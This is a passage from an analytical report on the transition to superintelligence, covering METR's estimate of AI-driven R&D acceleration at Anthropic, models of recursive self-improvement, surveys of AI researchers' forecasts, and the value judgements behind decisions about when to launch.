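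METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. The volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 of human work. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each, which at that rate would pay for about a 4 per cent improvement by people. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The developers of both have built stronger models since.

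### METR's inspection of Anthropic

Anthropic has set itself a warning line. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in a private version, where it said it had plausibly passed that factor. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97.

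METR's staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers, and published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning line.

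The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

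The results also depend on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but this is much harder to believe when unreleased models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If that is right and progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, it would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

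Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right about the tasks they had in mind, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. For example, if AI sped up 55 per cent of the work 12-fold and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long.

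METR's judgement is better evidence than a company's account of itself, since METR doesn't accept payment for its work. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR's team had some disagreements. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details might show other companies how to go faster, and promised a separate report from Anthropic. Anthropic's August claim that AI hadn't doubled its pace is therefore out of date at best, and may have been wrong at the time.

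### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Going twice as fast is not the same as accelerating without limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

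*a* + *b·c* > 1

where

- *a* is the percentage by which improvements come faster, as a direct result, when algorithms are 1 per cent better,
- *b* is the percentage by which improvements come faster when AI is 1 per cent more capable, and
- *c* is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms are 1 per cent better.

Good's argument assumes that the total is large enough. In most industries *a* alone is well below 1, because easy discoveries come first. If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.7, the total is 0.86 and growth gradually slows. If AI became more useful to researchers and *b* rose to 1.1, the total would be 1.07 and growth would speed up. A fairly small change can therefore determine whether an acceleration dies out or sustains itself.

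Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, using the Epoch index, that the feedback would be strong enough only if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9 per cent and fourfold at 15 per cent. On this estimate the feedback is still too weak, but they add that it has been getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

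An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45 per cent, and even making it free would cut the total by only half. Experiments might cause this kind of bottleneck, because even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to share the available chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

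METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a number similar to the reproduction number of an infection. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in the next round of development. The pace of progress alone can't show whether the number is above 1, because progress can be rapid while it is below 1, and it can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration.

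Earlier forecasts often put the transition at a few years. Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of mental work to being able to automate all of it, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, summarises his estimate and argues for a more cautious one. The median researcher surveyed for AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* thought there was an "about even chance" that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly right.

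The evidence so far gives little support to a takeoff within hours or days. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, about one every month or two, and each model has to exist before it can help with the next. A transition lasting a few years fits the measurements much better.

### Two sceptical arguments

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that an intelligence explosion needs growth to continue for much longer than we have reason to expect. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips, for example, took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that energy and materials are limited, and that exponential growth in computing power has often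 produced only steady gains in performance, as in computer chess.

One year of doubled progress at one company doesn't refute Thorstad, because he argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. But if AI is already close to human ability when an acceleration begins, a few years of it may be enough to be dangerous.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt that the transition will be fast in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. The last stage is slow because people have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise, and regulators want evidence of safety. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them.

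This is a good argument against expecting the whole economy to change in a year or two. It is weaker against a fast transition in AI, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow abilities could improve faster and faster while farms, schools and hospitals changed very little.

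### Why medicine and nanotechnology may lag

Suppose a new medicine needs four years of laboratory research and eight years of trials in people. If AI made the laboratory research ten times as fast, the medicine would arrive after 8.4 years instead of 12. AI could also help companies develop many more medicines at once, but that wouldn't shorten the wait for the first. Treatments for ageing are especially slow to test, because researchers can't show that people live longer until some of the participants would normally have died. They could instead measure signs of ageing in the blood or organs, but only if those signs reliably predict how long people live.

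Molecular nanotechnology faces a similar problem. Nobody can reliably calculate which of the reactions Drexler proposed would work, so engineers would have to test them, use the results to build better tools, and test again. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments because it could learn more from each one, but somebody would still have to obtain the materials and build the instruments and factories first. Genewein and colleagues warn that even an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and might not be able to cure ageing, upload brains or rearrange matter at will.

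Experts outside the AI companies often say that ordinary institutions change slowly. One of them says in Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight* that radical change in major systems "just takes longer than 4-5 years".

The dangers of AI may arrive sooner than its benefits. An AI can attack computers as soon as it is able to, while a cure must first go through trials. A fast transition might therefore begin with several years in which people faced most of the new risks but few of the medical gains. In Bostrom's model, a ten-year delay in treatments hardly changes the best launch date, but the model assumes that any catastrophe happens at launch.

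### Which route is ahead

AI has a large lead over the other routes to posthuman intelligence.

| Route | Present state | Main obstacle | Plausible time to posthuman ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Does many well-defined tasks that take people hours, and helps to build its successors | Judgement, and work that is hard to check | A few years to several decades |
| One round of embryo selection | On sale in the United States | Gains of only a few IQ points | Not achievable this way |
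| Repeated selection or editing | Nobody has had a child through repeated selection, and editing for intelligence has no legal route to a clinic in Britain or the United States | Making eggs and sperm from stem cells, safety and law | About 2060 at the earliest |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Paralysed people can use a computer about as well as someone with a mouse | A faster connection doesn't improve the rest of the brain | No good basis for a date |
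| Whole brain emulation | Complete wiring maps of a worm and a fruit fly | Recording living neurons and modelling how they learn | A few decades, or less with help from AI |
| Networks and organisations | Groups already do things no individual can | People's own limits, and the difficulty of coordinating them | Probably only with AI members |

These times are rough judgements. The date of 2060 assumes that repeated selection becomes available in 2035.

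Molecular nanotechnology is too far off to change the order of these routes soon. AI also has far more funding than the other routes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year, that each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, and that better algorithms make the same computing power three times as effective each year. Together, these increase effective computing power about elevenfold a year. Research on human eggs and brain tissue is not growing at a similar rate.

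It makes little sense to compare the routes as if people could simply pick one, because enhanced humans and emulations can help with the transition only if they exist when it happens. That holds even though there may be good reasons to trust them more than AI. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in about 2030 if governments do nothing, and its Plan A would postpone it to about 2040. Enhanced children who start work in 2060 would miss both dates. Even slower forecasts leave them little time. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047.

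The other routes could still matter if AI progress stalled or governments delayed it by decades. If the world came safely through the arrival of superintelligence, it could also use superintelligence to develop the other routes, so people could still become posthuman at their own pace. In that case, human enhancement would be one of the benefits of aligned AI but would come too late to help align it.

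### What AI researchers expect

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first surveys on how the transition might turn out. They approached 549 people, including members of conferences on AI and its philosophy, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. About a third (170) replied. The median reply gave an even chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents gave a 52 per cent chance that the long-run effect would be good or extremely good, a 31 per cent chance that it would be bad or extremely bad, and a 17 per cent chance of something in between.

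*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, describes a much larger survey. In 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals answered questions about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of these, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of those optimists, or about a third of everyone surveyed, gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

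Most AI experts in this survey were optimistic, and many feared extinction. Someone can expect a good outcome and still think there is a serious risk of human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 410 million expected deaths.

### How wording changes the answers

As a group, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The researchers may have pictured different obstacles for jobs, or may not have had settled views.

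AI Impacts, which ran the survey, also varied how it asked about dates. It asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have, say, a 50 per cent chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen by a particular year. Someone with a consistent forecast would give matching answers to both questions, but when people are asked the second way, their answers have tended to imply later dates.

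Questions about extinction show a similar problem. In 2022, AI Impacts asked one group about the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. It asked another group about the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The median answers were 5 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggests that the groups may have differed by chance, since many answers lay near the boundary between 5 and 10 per cent. A survey like this is too imprecise to support a policy that depends on whether the risk is 5 or 10 per cent.

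Researchers' forecasts also change quickly: between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Both surveys predate the agents and the acceleration of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now.

### Who answers

In 2022, AI Impacts approached about 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied. About 354 of them, or 48 per cent, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure for the whole group could range from 8 per cent, if none of the researchers who didn't reply shared that worry, to 91 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't tell from the replies alone where the true figure lies between them. People who are worried about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its dangers, as may people who are excited about it.

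The choice of whom to survey can matter even more. Surveys of people who attend meetings on existential risk mostly reach those who already take the danger seriously, while employees of AI companies have chosen to build the technology and may profit from it. AI researchers know how the systems work, but this doesn't make them good at predicting politics or the behaviour of minds that don't exist yet. People with a record of accurate forecasts, often called superforecasters, built that record mostly on questions that were resolved within months or a few years.

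In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, AI experts were much more hopeful about AI than the American public. The survey found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults.

But Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, found experts more worried than the public about a major accident or attack. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the general public. The two surveys sampled different people, and Pew asked about AI's overall effect while the Forecasting Research Institute asked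 about a single bad event. Someone can expect both a serious disaster and a large overall benefit. An event that kills 50 people is also far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so none of these figures is an estimate of the chance that a transition to superintelligence would end well.

### A forecast for the year 2300

Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition* (2020) collects forecasts on whether there will be a positive transition to a world with AI "radically smarter" than humans. The combined prediction of 415 forecasters was 50.8 per cent, with a range of 22 to 70 per cent.

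The question closes on 1 January 2300. Metaculus normally scores people on what happens, which rewards those who think carefully and correct their mistakes. But hardly any of these forecasters can expect to be alive in 2300, and at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a reward that arrives then is worth about one three-thousandth of the same reward today. A forecaster who wants a good record has more reason to work on questions that resolve soon, such as those about next year's elections.

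Forecasters who care only about their scores also have a reason to predict a good outcome even if they think it unlikely, because if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to lower those scores. Many people on Metaculus probably answer honestly anyway, because they find the question interesting. But a combined prediction near 50 per cent can also come from people who disagree strongly or have no idea. The wide range suggests that this one does, so it is better evidence of disagreement than of an even chance.

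## The value judgements behind each scenario

Suppose a group of forecasters agree that a superintelligence launched today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that each year of safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point. Whether they should want to launch today or wait still depends on what they value.

### Whose interests count

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which counts only existing people. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too, even if our choices determine whether they are ever born.

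*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known impersonal argument about delay. Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain took 10¹⁷ of them, the computers could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster would therefore mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay. Even if only biological humans counted, with ten billion living around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

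Although this sounds like a reason to hurry, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

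The number of stars doesn't affect this trade. If people stayed on Earth for a billion years, far fewer lives would be at stake, but a percentage point would be worth the same delay.

The person-affecting counterpart, calculated for this report, is very different. With a 20 per cent risk, removing one percentage point raises the chance of success from 80 to 81 per cent, which is an improvement of one part in 80. If 2.5 per cent of people die each year, as in Bostrom's 2026 model, each year of waiting costs people now alive 2.5 per cent of their chance to benefit. The longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point is therefore

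(0.01 / 0.80) ÷ 0.025 = 0.5 years

In the opening example, a year of research removes only one percentage point. It would have to remove two to justify the wait.

The same formula works for other values and assumptions if the 2.5 per cent is replaced with the share of the expected benefit lost by waiting a year.

| What a year of waiting costs | Yearly loss | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
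| One year of a billion-year future | 0.0000001% | 12.5 million years |
| One year of a 10,000-year future | 0.01% | 125 years |
| A chance that some other danger destroys civilisation | 0.1% | 12.5 years |
| Deaths of existing people at today's rate | 0.76% | 20 months |
| A 1% discount on all future welfare | 1% | 15 months |
| Deaths of existing people at Bostrom's assumed rate | 2.5% | 6 months |

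The two views differ by a factor of 25 million only if the future is immensely long, later welfare counts as much as earlier welfare, and waiting is otherwise safe. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year, the impersonal figure falls to 12.5 years, only 25 times the person-affecting one. An impersonal view also doesn't require waiting for perfect safety. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

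The choice also depends on the death rate. At today's rate, even someone who cared only about existing people would choose to wait in the opening example.

### Problems with both views

The impersonal view can let tiny probabilities dominate every decision. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers a one-in-a-million chance that an AI model kills everyone. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths if we count only people now alive, and 10 billion if we count the 10¹⁶ future people that Bostrom once estimated the Earth might support. Some estimates that include space settlement are so large that even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so taking the arithmetic literally would rule out even ordinary activities.

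Häggström still sympathizes with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. But he now considers it unnecessary in arguments about AI, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster AI because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of living people. He points out that people almost never judge other decisions by their effects over billions of years. His opponents answer that few other decisions could cause human extinction. Barnett is right about how people usually decide, but future lives could still matter.

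The person-affecting view does not easily account for harm to later generations. Bostrom notes that almost any important policy changes who meets whom and which children they have. Most of us would think it monstrous to adopt a technology that made everyone alive slightly happier but condemned everyone born after 2150 to misery. Yet on a strict person-affecting view, adopting it would wrong nobody, because different people would be born if it were rejected.

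A person-affecting view can avoid some of this by counting what living people want as well as how long they live. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström says he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's model omits this concern, since it includes only people's concern for others already alive. If many people feel as he does, protecting the future also serves people alive now.

Bostrom saw the conflict between the two views in 2003. He thought that if nobody alive could live long enough to enjoy the settled universe, extinction would deprive existing people of about 40 years of life each, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But if they had even a 1 per cent chance of living that long, they might have an enormous amount to gain and would want both speed and safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops this idea. It doesn't show that he has abandoned the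 impersonal view, though he wrote when he posted it that the impersonal analysis "might never get done".

Someone who gives weight to both views has to decide how to combine them. If she adds up everyone's welfare, future people outnumber living ones so heavily that the impersonal view outweighs the other. If she gives the views equal weight and treats a successful launch as equally good on both, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth about a year's delay.

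### Who has to agree

A launch might also be wrong because nobody asked the people it endangered. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the family in the back whether he can jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. In August 2025, just before the release of GPT-5, Häggström complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

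In medicine, informed consent gives every patient a veto. Häggström accepts that giving everyone on Earth a veto would in effect ban any project that affects many people. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He also argues that even a successful launch would transform work and society, and that this gives the public a claim to decide, regardless of the risk of extinction.

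One reply is that nobody agreed to the present situation either, in which people die of age and disease every day. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that we endanger other people whenever we drive to work or pass on the flu. He concludes that imposing a risk can't be wrong in itself, so people have to argue about how large the risk is.

Decker is right about small risks, and Häggström agrees that imposing a small enough chance of catastrophe would not require anyone's permission. But drivers follow rules made by legislatures, and most people both benefit from traffic and are endangered by it. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery also supports Häggström's position, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the patient will die without the operation.

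The reply is stronger against a permanent ban. A majority that forbids a launch also decides for people who would rather take the chance, and some of them will die waiting. Requiring a majority therefore doesn't settle the matter until people agree on what happens without one. Häggström assumes that nobody may launch in that case.

### What majority consent could mean

People would need to say how much risk they accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would tolerate from AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because after 35 releases with a 2 per cent risk each, the chance of extinction would exceed 50 per cent.

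The highest risk a vote would allow also depends on the size of the majority required. Suppose five voters would accept a risk of at most 0, 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 per cent. A simple majority of three would approve a launch at 1 per cent risk, but a rule that required four votes would lower the limit to 0.1 per cent.

No institution can hold a world election. Governments could hold referendums or campaign on a treaty before ratifying it, but billions of people live in countries without free elections. A panel of citizens chosen by lot from every country could spend months questioning experts, though everyone else would have to accept its authority. Counting votes by population would give Americans about 4 per cent of the vote, although most of the leading companies are American. About a quarter of the world's people are children, who have the most years to lose and normally can't vote. A launch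 that 60 per cent of people agreed to would still endanger more than three billion who had not agreed.

Voting on conditions, such as the highest acceptable risk and who should assess it, might be more practical than voting on a date. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk, so voters would be agreeing to trust the assessors. Häggström cites polls that suggest most people in Western countries want to slow the race to superintelligence. These polls are evidence against assuming consent, but people can answer a poll without making an informed decision.

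In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) leaves open whether a great future must come about through a just process. Someone who thinks it must could condemn a company for launching without permission even if everyone then lived happily for a thousand years.

### Who gets the gains

A launch that raises average welfare may still leave most people no better off. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside the question of who would receive the profits, for example the leading country's citizens or the people who ran the project.

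Suppose everyone starts with the same income, and superintelligence could either double it for everyone or multiply it by 100 for a tenth of the population and leave the rest unchanged. The second option would raise average income almost elevenfold. But someone who thinks each doubling of income benefits a person equally would choose the first, because the second gives people an average of only about two thirds of a doubling.

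Bostrom observed in 2003 that Bill Gates didn't seem to have dramatically greater well-being than many people with far less money. If great wealth adds so little, its owners could share it and lose almost no well-being. If the economy grew 1,000-fold and they gave away 1 per cent of the output, everyone else would share ten times what the whole world produces today. But Bostrom also expected technology to offer new ways to turn wealth into well-being, such as longer life and greater mental powers, in which case unequal wealth would lead to unequal lifespans and mental abilities.

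People who care only about how well everyone lives could accept a world supported by the owners' gifts, but those who object to depending on others' goodwill could not, because the owners might stop giving.

### Could one lasting authority be acceptable?

A singleton, or single world authority, could guarantee that everyone kept a share of the gains. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks an outcome with several competing powers would probably be worse. People who mainly fear war or an arms race may agree. Those who think people should govern themselves will object even to a kind ruler, and those who suspect that today's moral beliefs contain serious mistakes will not want a singleton to make them permanent.

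Suppose, using invented numbers, that a singleton would certainly survive but has only a 30 per cent chance of starting with good values, and can never change the values it starts with. A world of many powers might destroy itself, but if it survives it has a 60 per cent chance of working out good values over time. Let a future with good values be worth 100, one with poor values 10, and destruction 0. The singleton is then worth 37 on average, while the world of many powers is worth 64 multiplied by its chance of survival. The singleton is better only if that chance is below about 58 per cent.

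An authority that stopped wars and the most dangerous technologies but left everything else to its members would be easier to accept, especially if they could replace its officials. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can steer itself towards a very good future. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would think carefully before making major decisions. He would rather aim for this than for any particular ideal society, because we know so little about what the best futures are like. One way he suggests to keep options open is to make commitments explicitly temporary.

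A ban on superintelligence could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the launch date arrived, officials might decide to wait a little longer, and do the same at the next date. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group would have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, so the danger is greatest when one country or international body controls the timing.

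### Is survival enough?

Humanity might survive the transition and share the gains fairly, yet still end up with a much worse future than it could have had. MacAskill thinks humanity's chance of surviving this century is above 80 per cent, but he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future.

If people have an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a surviving future is worth 10 per cent of the best possible one, removing all risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 per cent, a gain of 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value in the 80 per cent of cases where people survive, a gain of 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good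 as removing every risk to survival.

MacAskill adds that worlds which only narrowly avoid extinction are likely to be badly coordinated, so saving them may achieve less than it seems.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is hard if the island is small and far away. A future might need to get several things right at once, with its total value found by multiplying how well it does on each. If it achieved 60 per cent of what was possible on each of five things, it would have only about 8 per cent of the best possible value. A society that most people today would call a utopia might still fall far short of the best possible future.

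Someone who doesn't measure futures against the best imaginable one can reject this. If a society free of poverty, war and disease counts as 90 per cent of the best, removing the risk to survival adds 18 percentage points and perfecting the surviving futures adds only 8. A person-affecting view also gives much less weight to a shortfall that mostly concerns people who may never exist.

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that flourishing may be hard to influence. If a problem is 36 times as large but progress on it is 36 times as difficult, working on it does no more good than working on the smaller problem. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly equally important.

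*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing. If 5 per cent of surviving futures were as bad as the best are good, and the rest were worth 10 per cent, the average would fall to 4.5 per cent. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count between 4 and 10 times as much as happiness. If the terrible futures consisted of suffering, counting it four times as much would lower the average to about minus 10 per cent, making survival worse than extinction. MacAskill takes such futures seriously but expects them to be less common than missed opportunities. Someone who thinks terrible futures are likely, or gives suffering still more weight, might not want a transition even if it carried no risk of extinction.

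### What each scenario requires

In the table, each scenario turns out as its supporters hope, so anyone who rejects it disagrees with them about values, not forecasts. In the first row, for example, the superintelligence is aligned, but its makers took a large risk in building it. Other value judgements could also support or condemn these scenarios.

| Scenario | A judgement needed to call it good | A judgement that would condemn it |
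|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence soon | Saving people now alive justifies a large risk to everyone | Nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their agreement |
| Aligned superintelligence after a long delay | Greater safety for everyone who might ever live is worth the deaths during the wait | We owe more to the old and sick people alive now than to people who may never exist |
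| Enhanced humans first | Parents may choose their children's abilities, and it matters that humans guide the transition | Parents should accept their children's talents as they come |
| Emulations first | A mind matters for what it thinks and feels, whatever it is made of | A copy can't make up for the death of the person whose brain the scan destroyed |
| Replacement by successors | Happier minds are worth having even at the cost of our own species | Humanity's survival matters in itself, and no amount of welfare in other beings can replace it |
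| No transition | Human life as it is now is good enough, and worth protecting at the cost of longer or better lives | It is wrong to give up for ever on preventing deaths from disease and ageing |
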